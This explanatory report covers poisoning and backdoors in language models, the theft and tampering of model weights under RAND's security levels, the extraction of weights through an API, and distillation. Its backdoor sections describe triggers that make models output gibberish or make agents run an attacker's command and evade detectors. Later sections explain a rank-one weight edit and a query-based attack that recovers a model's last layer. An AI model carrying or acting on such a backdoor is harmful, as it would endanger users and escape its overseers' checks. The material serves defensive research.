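Some poisoned data makes a model worse for everyone who asks about a subject. For example, the model might give every hospital wrong advice about a drug. Other poisoned data plants a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a specific trigger appears. A model with a backdoor might leave allergies out of a letter only when the letter mentions a particular clinic.

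In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). NYU Langone, the New York health system where the study's senior researcher works, reports that popular benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a model can answer all of them correctly and still repeat a false claim about a treatment that none of them mentions.

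### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, at least for simple backdoors. Earlier backdoor experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a huge amount of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew.

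Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, but used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of size. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100.

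The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

That is 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

The planted behaviour was very narrow. The model produced gibberish, which is obvious and among the easiest things to teach a model. The researchers also measured it after the first stage of training, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The study is good evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial product.

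Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own and estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a training set. This estimate may be too low, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the other study, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, including some poisoned ones that taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. If the hospital had 5,000 letters, 90 would be less than 2% of them. The numbers could be quite different for another model and another behaviour, but the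 hospital shouldn't expect extra letters to protect it.

These experiments cast doubt on one recommendation in the NSA's guidance, published five months earlier. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. In the experiments, a hundred times as much clean data made almost no difference.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

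Souly and colleagues removed some of their backdoors by training the models further. After 100 corrective examples, the trigger worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo less than 30% of the time, and a similar method cut the success rate to almost zero on Pythia 6.9B, an open model. But the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, almost the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write such examples. Ordinary clean data also worked on Llama 3.1 8B when the model was trained on it after the poisoned data, but it took about 100,000 examples, far more than the hospital has.

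A more recent experiment produced backdoors that lasted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was supposed to make the agent run a command that would let the attacker execute any program on the user's machine.

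The researchers gave the largest model 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. It did so for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single try, but it is reasonable because a real agent may meet the same trigger many times. Later training on clean data hardly weakened the backdoor, and models trained without the poisoned data never ran the command.

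This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the one that produced gibberish. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 of them. With 2,500, the rare string worked for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The researchers didn't test the more effective trigger with so few poisoned documents, so nobody knows how few it would need.

Larger models were also more vulnerable. The file-path trigger worked for 13.1% of requests on the smallest model and 51.9% on the middle one. Graf and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. The poison raised their largest model's preference by 19 percentage points before clean instruction training, but by only 2.6 afterwards. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

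The two experiments differed in model size, what the researchers planted and how they measured it, so the results can both be right. The results may have differed because ordinary chat training includes plenty of fair comparisons, which weaken a general preference, but nothing about how to respond to a rare trigger.

Backdoors introduced during fine-tuning can last too. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes models that picked up a backdoor from a single poisoned dataset and showed it on more than ten tasks they had not been trained on. The backdoors stayed active after further fine-tuning on other data. If the hospital's base model has a backdoor, training it on clean letters may well not remove it.

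### Vetting sources

The NSA advises organisations to take data from authoritative sources where they can, and to ask suppliers of datasets and base models to certify that their data is free of known compromises. This helps against careless or dishonest suppliers and anonymous uploads. But the certificate covers only problems the supplier knows about, so a supplier that had overlooked poisoned data could sign it in good faith.

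For data from the open web, the guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could use an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This works less well for facts that appear on only one or two pages. Graf and colleagues propose an easy way to guard against planted comments: remove comments from pages before training or filter them separately.

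According to the guidance, an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it yet. The hospital can easily follow that advice for its own training set, but not for the base model, since developers train nearly all capable language models on web text. The best it can do is ask how the developer filtered the data and what evidence there is that the filters work.

### Hashes, signatures and version logs

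If the publisher of an image dataset includes a hash for every image, developers can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops an attacker who buys expired domains and replaces the images they hosted. Developers will also lose some good data, because website owners resize and replace images for innocent reasons. Hashes don't help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher computed them, or if developers crawl the data themselves, because then they have no earlier version to compare with.

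The NSA also recommends that each person who changes a dataset sign the new version, and that the organisation record every change in a log that nobody can rewrite. If the database fails its check before training, the organisation should stop and investigate. The check would catch an intruder who alters the hospital's letters after staff have approved them. It wouldn't stop an employee who is allowed to edit the letters, although the log would show who made the change.

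The CNIL recommends recording which version of a dataset each model was trained on. This record is most useful after someone discovers poisoned data. Without it, the hospital might have to retrain every model, because it couldn't tell which ones were trained on the bad letters.

The hospital has an advantage over developers that train on the web because it keeps the original letters in its patient records. It can compare the training set with the originals and investigate any difference other than the removal of names. The comparison would miss a false letter that someone had entered into the patient record, but that letter would endanger the patient even if the hospital didn't use AI.

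### Filters and anomaly detection

Filters check the content of the data for poison. The NSA recommends using software to find statistically unusual examples and cleaning the data again before every round of training. These methods can catch random text, mislabelled examples and phrases that recur suspiciously often. They would probably have caught much of the poison in the 250-document study, because that poison was mostly gibberish.

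Poison that reads like normal writing is much harder to catch. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment also looked like ordinary technical writing.

A filter for backdoors also has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker needs 250 and plants 5,000, a filter that removes 95% of them still leaves 250.

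A filter may fail even when it has been trained on examples of the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained a classifier to sort fine-tuning examples into clean ones and four types of poison. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Depending on the type, between 4,266 and 11,965 poisoned examples got past it. A real defender would do worse, because they wouldn't have thousands of labelled examples of the attack.

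Developers can also check what a model writes. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The method had an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful text a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It works whether a false statement came from an attack or a mistake, but it can only check claims that the database covers.

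### Testing for triggers

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 letters and finds no failures. It can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand letters like those. The test doesn't measure how the model handles letters that contain a trigger, because an attacker will choose one that ordinary letters don't contain. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests and never ran the attacker's command on a set of ordinary requests.

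Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 30 years. A close guess may not help, because when Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the trigger, the models usually behaved normally.

For the same reason, monitoring a model's performance won't reveal a backdoor. The NSA's guidance says that a gradual decline usually means the world has changed since training, while a sudden drop suggests an attack. This rule is sensible for attacks that make a model worse, but a backdoored model keeps performing well until someone uses the trigger.

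Researchers are therefore trying to find triggers by examining the model itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a program that reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but when Khilar changed the attack to evade the program, it found none of 16. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes another method, which needs examples of backdoored models for comparison. It reached an AUC of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5.

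Inspecting a model's internal activity has similar limits. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with a harmless trigger that makes it switch from English to French. A detector that identified the language from the model's internal activity still classified the text as English through most of the later stages of processing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals that reliably appeared with similar triggers, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour, while switching off certain other signals did.

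These tests are worth running because they catch careless attackers and sometimes careful ones, and a positive result is a good reason to reject a model. A negative result rules out only the kinds of backdoor the test can find, so the model's owner should also limit the harm a missed backdoor could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect and asking a person to approve risky ones, which works even if the owner doesn't know the trigger.

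### Is this a real danger?

The main objection to spending money on these defenses is that few attacks have been proven outside the laboratory. The best-known case is probably Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. Tay was a crude system, and nobody had to search for a hidden trigger. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that search documents or take actions, malicious text the model reads during use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

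Anthropic adds that attackers have trouble getting their text into a particular developer's dataset. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

The lack of known cases is only limited evidence that models are free of backdoors, because a good backdoor is designed to go unnoticed, few organisations look for one, and a developer that found one might not announce it. But it would also be wrong to assume, without evidence, that many commercial models already contain backdoors. The experiments show that an attack takes few resources once someone has access to the data, and that it can be very hard to find afterwards.

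Spending on defences should depend on how much damage corrupted data could do. A frontier developer has good reason to pay for research on filters and trigger detection, because corrupted data could force it to repeat a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and would affect every company that builds on its model. The hospital would get more from restricting who can edit the training letters, comparing them with the patient records and keeping a signed log. These measures are cheap and also catch accidental errors, which are much more common than sabotage.

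## How could model weights be stolen or altered, and what protects them?

Most ways of stealing model weights would work on any valuable file. An intruder logs in with a stolen password, an employee takes a bribe, or someone finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. Well-known security measures can stop most criminals, but nobody has shown that a company can keep out a powerful state that makes the theft a top priority. Altering the weights can be easier than stealing them because a damaging change may involve far less data than the whole file.

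### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft describes 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to copying the weights. RAND included a technique if it found evidence that real attackers had used it, or if enough of the experts it consulted considered it realistic.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
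| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the system that decides who may log in |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Planting malicious code in machine learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Working out a computer's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions |
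| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Hacking a supplier that has access to the company's systems |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only five of the vectors are specific to AI. One is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without accessing the weights.

Many of the other attack methods are mundane. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

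Attackers combine several techniques, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. For example, heavy spending on keeping hackers out does not protect a company from an employee who leaves with a disk containing the weights.

### Five kinds of attacker, five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. Each security level describes the protection that would probably stop the matching class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

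| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, multi-factor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
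| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Very few copies, restricted ways to use them, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
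| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or purpose-built secure hardware, and no one working alone |

SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, applied everywhere, and the company assumes that its employees are honest. At SL3, it has to assume that an attacker already works there or knows of a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered. At SL4, it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of trusting software for them.

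The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would still protect the weights after all the others had failed. The security team grows too, from at least two dozen people at SL3 (or 5% of the company's staff, if that is more) to about 100 at SL4.

RAND wrote the levels for developers of the most capable models and did not intend them as a compliance standard. The hospital group could meet most of SL2 with commercial products. It should probably add some of SL3's controls on insiders, since its staff can access both the fine-tuned weights and the patient records.

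### What the expert estimates can show

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND discussed the draft scores with the experts, held workshops and settled on figures near the middle of their opinions, disregarding claims that known cases contradicted. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the technique the defence was meant to stop.

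Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for criminal syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Getting a trained spy hired scores 1 for criminal syndicates, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. Eight of the 38 techniques are probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals might overlook them.

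In these scores, an attack counts as successful if it merely brings the attacker closer to stealing the weights, so a score of 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of theft. The scores are also for a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 protection, so they don't measure how well SL3 or SL4 would work.

Each score also covers just one attempt. If a technique has a 10% chance of success and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

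1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

RAND would give that technique its lowest score. A company with many enemies therefore can't safely ignore everything that scores 1.

The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states. Evidence about states is scarce because most of their operations stay secret. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about never became public. RAND concludes that its estimates may be too low. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check the secret cases.

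The scores also describe attackers in 2024. AI models have since become much better at finding software flaws, so a small group may now be able to do what once took a larger one. The five classes are still useful for describing attackers, but the scores need updating.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. At SL2, a developer stores weights only on servers and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, it keeps them in a few central places, and researchers can't make another copy just for convenience.

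Encryption protects stored copies of the weights. A thief who steals an encrypted disk cannot read them without the key, so the developer keeps the key in a separate system. But an intruder who controls the computer running the model may be able to read the decrypted weights from its memory.

SL3 therefore restricts what even authorised people can do. Most of them can use the model only through functions that security staff have reviewed, such as one that accepts and returns text. RAND warns that some functions look safer than they are. If a function returns one chosen weight, for example, a program can call it a trillion times to collect the others. Researchers who need to run their own code can do so on a server that releases only a small amount of data, or in a room with no network connection.

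Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, up to 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The exact number matters less when access is tightly restricted, because someone who can only send text to a model can't simply copy its weights.

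Two-person approval prevents a dishonest employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, from acting alone. At least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights, and a senior executive must be among those who approve a new full copy. The rule fails if the software has an emergency button that skips it, or if an attacker controls two employees' computers and approves the change overnight. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give other staff a chance to notice.

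### Insiders

An employee who helps a thief may not know whom they are helping. RAND points out that a recruiter can invent an identity and a motive. The recruiter might claim to be campaigning for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. Employees can also let attackers in by accident, such as by leaving a password in a public code repository.

Insider theft can be simple. Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and data-centre software into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took documents, not weights, but weights would have been at similar risk if he had been free to copy them.

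At SL3, the company monitors how employees use the weights, screens those with access every six months, and gives staff an easy way to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that in almost 40% of cases that led to a conviction, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports having a reporting system, though it doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved the same way. Colleagues may also remember warning signs more readily after an arrest.

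Some companies also set traps, such as a fake weights file that no employee has a reason to open. Opening it triggers an alert. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps were ineffective, but a trap may catch an intruder who is searching blindly.

### Confidential computing

The EU's code suggests using confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running. The weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside an isolated area of the processor called a trusted execution environment.

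The owner of the weights needs to know that the area is genuine before releasing the key. This check is called attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the code loaded into the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code.
4. If both match, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that only the protected area can read.

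With this arrangement, a developer could run its model in a hospital or a cloud company's data centre without showing the weights to anyone there. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was important. RAND says the approved code must return only the model's answers, never the weights or the key.

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If the approved program has a bug that lets a user read its memory, it will still pass attestation. Programs that run large models are complicated and rely on a lot of outside software, so the developer needs to keep the part inside the protected area as small as possible.

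The processor can also leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. SL5 requires every inference to take the same time whatever the weights are, which prevents leaks through timing but wastes some computing power.

Physical access is another weakness. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics chips did not protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys used for attestation on Intel and AMD systems and could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires someone to open the server, so guards and locks still matter even where the chip is supposed to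 protect data from the building's owner.

### Slowing the way out

A limit on outbound traffic takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Since a byte is eight bits, the file contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take

8 × 10^12 / 10^8 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At 1 megabit a second, it would take

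8 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

A security team could easily miss a theft that takes one night, but it has a much better chance of stopping one that takes three months. The limit on transfer speed must apply to all connections combined, because a thief could otherwise use ten connections to copy the weights ten times as fast.

A thief may need a smaller file than the original. A version with four bits per weight often works well, and stealing that version would cut the 93 days to about 46. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. A quarter of the four-bit version would take less than 12 days. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full file.

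RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hinder legitimate work. Each group may be right about some systems. RAND suggests that at SL4 a protected site should send out no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. For the trillion-parameter model, that is about 13,000 bits a second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text a second. A research cluster might manage with that, but a popular chatbot sends out far more. Its developer would have to divide the service among many protected sites, or allow more traffic and check that the outgoing data is really text.

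Traffic limits do little to protect small files. If the hospital's additional weights from QLoRA take up 200 megabytes, an attacker could send them out at 1 megabit a second in under half an hour. Traffic limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. SL4 therefore bans phones and USB sticks near the servers.

### Altering the weights

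Someone who can write to the weights file can replace it with another model, damage it or change how the model behaves in a few situations. Many defences against theft work less well against tampering, because the attacker doesn't need to copy a large file out of the system and may only need to send in a tiny one.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that researchers published in 2022 to correct individual facts in a language model, shows how small the change can be. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices and x is the list of numbers representing the text at that point, the model calculates Wx. ROME adds a small correction built from two lists of numbers, u and v:

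W′x = Wx + u(v · x)

The term v · x measures how closely the text matches a chosen subject, such as the name of a drug. It is close to zero for most other text, so the model behaves normally there. When the drug appears, the correction pushes the model towards a different answer, which could be a wrong dose.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, u and v together contain 18,432 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes at two bytes each. The matrix itself has nearly 59 million numbers.

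In a laboratory experiment described in *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious software module to change a model's weights after the computer had loaded them into the graphics chip's memory. This attack leaves the file on disk unchanged, so a hash check of the file would not detect it. Security tools that monitor only the main processor can also miss it. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells software to detect such attacks. Their experiment shows that the attack is possible, but it does not measure how often criminals use it.

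Many programs need to read the weights but very few need to change them, so an organisation can make the stored file read-only for almost everyone and keep a clean copy disconnected from the network. It can also compare the running system with a trusted version at intervals, which RAND recommends for the software that guards the weights. Checking signatures on model files helps detect a swapped file. The organisation still needs to control what software runs beside the model, because malicious code there can wait to act until after the checks.

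### What developers say they have reached

Anthropic gave one of the more detailed public accounts of how it protects model weights in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections. It described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, a list of permitted software on employees' computers, and preliminary limits on outbound traffic. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

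ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and doesn't match RAND's SL3 exactly. Anthropic's policy at the time covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. Critics argued that the company probably failed to meet its standard because its models run in other companies' data centres, where staff can physically reach the machines. Anthropic's defenders replied that it had considered those staff. Outsiders can't settle the argument without seeing the controls and test results.

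Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to set security targets. Its February 2025 safety framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with serious cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers. These targets don't show which level the company has reached.

Outside estimates are rougher still. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, assumed that a fictional leading American developer would be at about SL2 in early 2026. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in its lower levels. The leading companies are plausibly between SL2 and SL3 overall, with some stronger controls, but nobody has published an audit to confirm this.

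### Known leaks and break-ins

Both leaks that RAND mentions came from people outside the company, after the developer had shared the weights. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. A developer that hands out copies therefore depends on the security of everyone who receives one. The hospital would be in the same position as these recipients if it licensed a closed model.

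A more common crime is to use a model without permission. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over poorly protected models. The agent used them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, while the victims paid for the computing. The attackers did not need to copy the weights. A hospital that leaves its model open to the internet could suffer this kind of attack even if nobody wants to steal the model itself. Ordinary login controls would prevent much of this misuse.

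The public record probably understates how often model weights are stolen. A spy agency that copied a leading model would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim might never notice because the original file would still be there.

### What stronger security costs

Many researchers work directly with the weights, changing them, measuring what happens inside the model and writing new code several times a day. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow. Strict controls could therefore slow both research that helps developers find dangerous behaviour and research that makes models more capable.

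SL4 would cost more. RAND doubts that popular machine learning software could pass the required security review because it depends on so many other programs. The developer would have to secure that software or write its own. The security team could also veto changes the company wanted for commercial reasons. A company that adopted SL4 while its competitors didn't might fall behind, so each company has a reason to wait.

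Experts still disagree about whether SL5 is attainable. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could reach it yet, and that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 would need new hardware that stores the weights, runs the model and can't release the weights even to its owner, and RAND knew of no such device. Some of its experts thought that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

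Public evidence can't prove either group right, but RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations. That seems more achievable for a model kept on an isolated research network than for one that serves millions of people. Security that falls short of SL5 is still useful, because even a rich state can afford only a few billion-dollar operations.

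Several groups are trying to make SL5 practical. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach it in the United States in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A taskforce is developing a standard for the level, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that such security is hard to combine with productivity. Early work on a standard has concentrated on things companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Planning these early makes sense even for a developer that is unsure it will need SL5, because it can't add a shielded data centre in a few weeks.

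### Protecting the knowledge behind the weights

Thieves may steal the methods a developer used to train its model even if the weights are secure. RAND's July 2026 report on these algorithmic insights estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model to run immediately, a better training method can be used for many future models, but only with enough chips, data and skilled staff.

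Traffic limits can't protect an idea that someone can explain in a few sentences. RAND lists 44 attack vectors for insights, including conversations with former employees and glances at a laptop screen. Participants in its expert workshop worried most about people. Internal AI assistants are a newer risk, because an assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a secret project to an employee who shouldn't know about it.

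RAND's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that each employee learns only what their work requires. RAND sets out five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The fourth includes shielded rooms and restrictions on foreign travel, and the fifth bans remote work on the protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

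These restrictions would interfere with research more than the rules for weights do, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The restrictions would also be hard to justify for a technique that competitors will discover within weeks. RAND lets each company decide which insights deserve protection, and a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for most of its insights.

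### When a developer publishes the weights

A developer can no longer keep weights secret by encrypting its own copy, limiting staff access or slowing outbound traffic once it has published them. It can still close a customer's account or block a dangerous request on its own service, but these measures don't affect copies running on other people's computers.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) describes these risks and reports that open models are helping China close its gap in AI capability with the United States. Publishing weights also has benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. RAND says the decision to publish should depend on whether the model is dangerous enough to justify controlling access. Developers need to decide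 this before release because they can't reverse publication afterwards.

The developer of a public model must still protect the official download from tampering, and an organisation that fine-tunes the model may have to protect its own changes more carefully than if the base model were closed. A thief who stole only the hospital's small file of additional weights could download the public base model for free and immediately start looking for patients' details, whereas with a closed base model the thief would be missing the rest of the weights.

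## Can a model be copied through its own interface?

Someone who can only send questions to a model can sometimes work out a small part of its weights, but nobody has publicly recovered all the weights of a commercial language model this way. Developers worry more about distillation, in which that person trains another model to imitate the answers, copying the original's abilities without its weights. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

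### Recovering weights by asking questions

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models using ordinary customer access. The last layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every possible next token. If g is the internal result, a list of h numbers, and W is the layer's table of weights, the scores z are

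z = Wg

The number h is the model's width, and larger models tend to be wider. W has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the LLaMA models the researchers describe have widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

An attacker can find the width, h, by sending many random prompts and recording the list of scores each one returns. Once the attacker has h independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists, called the rank, equals the width. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at almost exactly that number. The attacker can also recover W from these lists, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

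OpenAI's interface showed customers probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers boosted four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with the token that was already first, and corrected for the boost. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Recovering the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other, but did not extract it. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the results.

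OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Preventing customers from combining score changes with visible probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing score changes would stop it, but some customers use them to keep a model's output in a set format.

The attack recovers very little of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it, and a thief can't run a model with the last layer alone.

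### What distillation copies

To distil a model, a company sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The student's quality depends partly on how many answers the company collects and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable because they show the student how to reach a result as well as the result itself. The teacher can also grade the student's work, and the student's developer can use those grades for further training.

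The student doesn't automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards. If the company collects answers about coding but no examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests, the student has no refusals to learn from.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed public count. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

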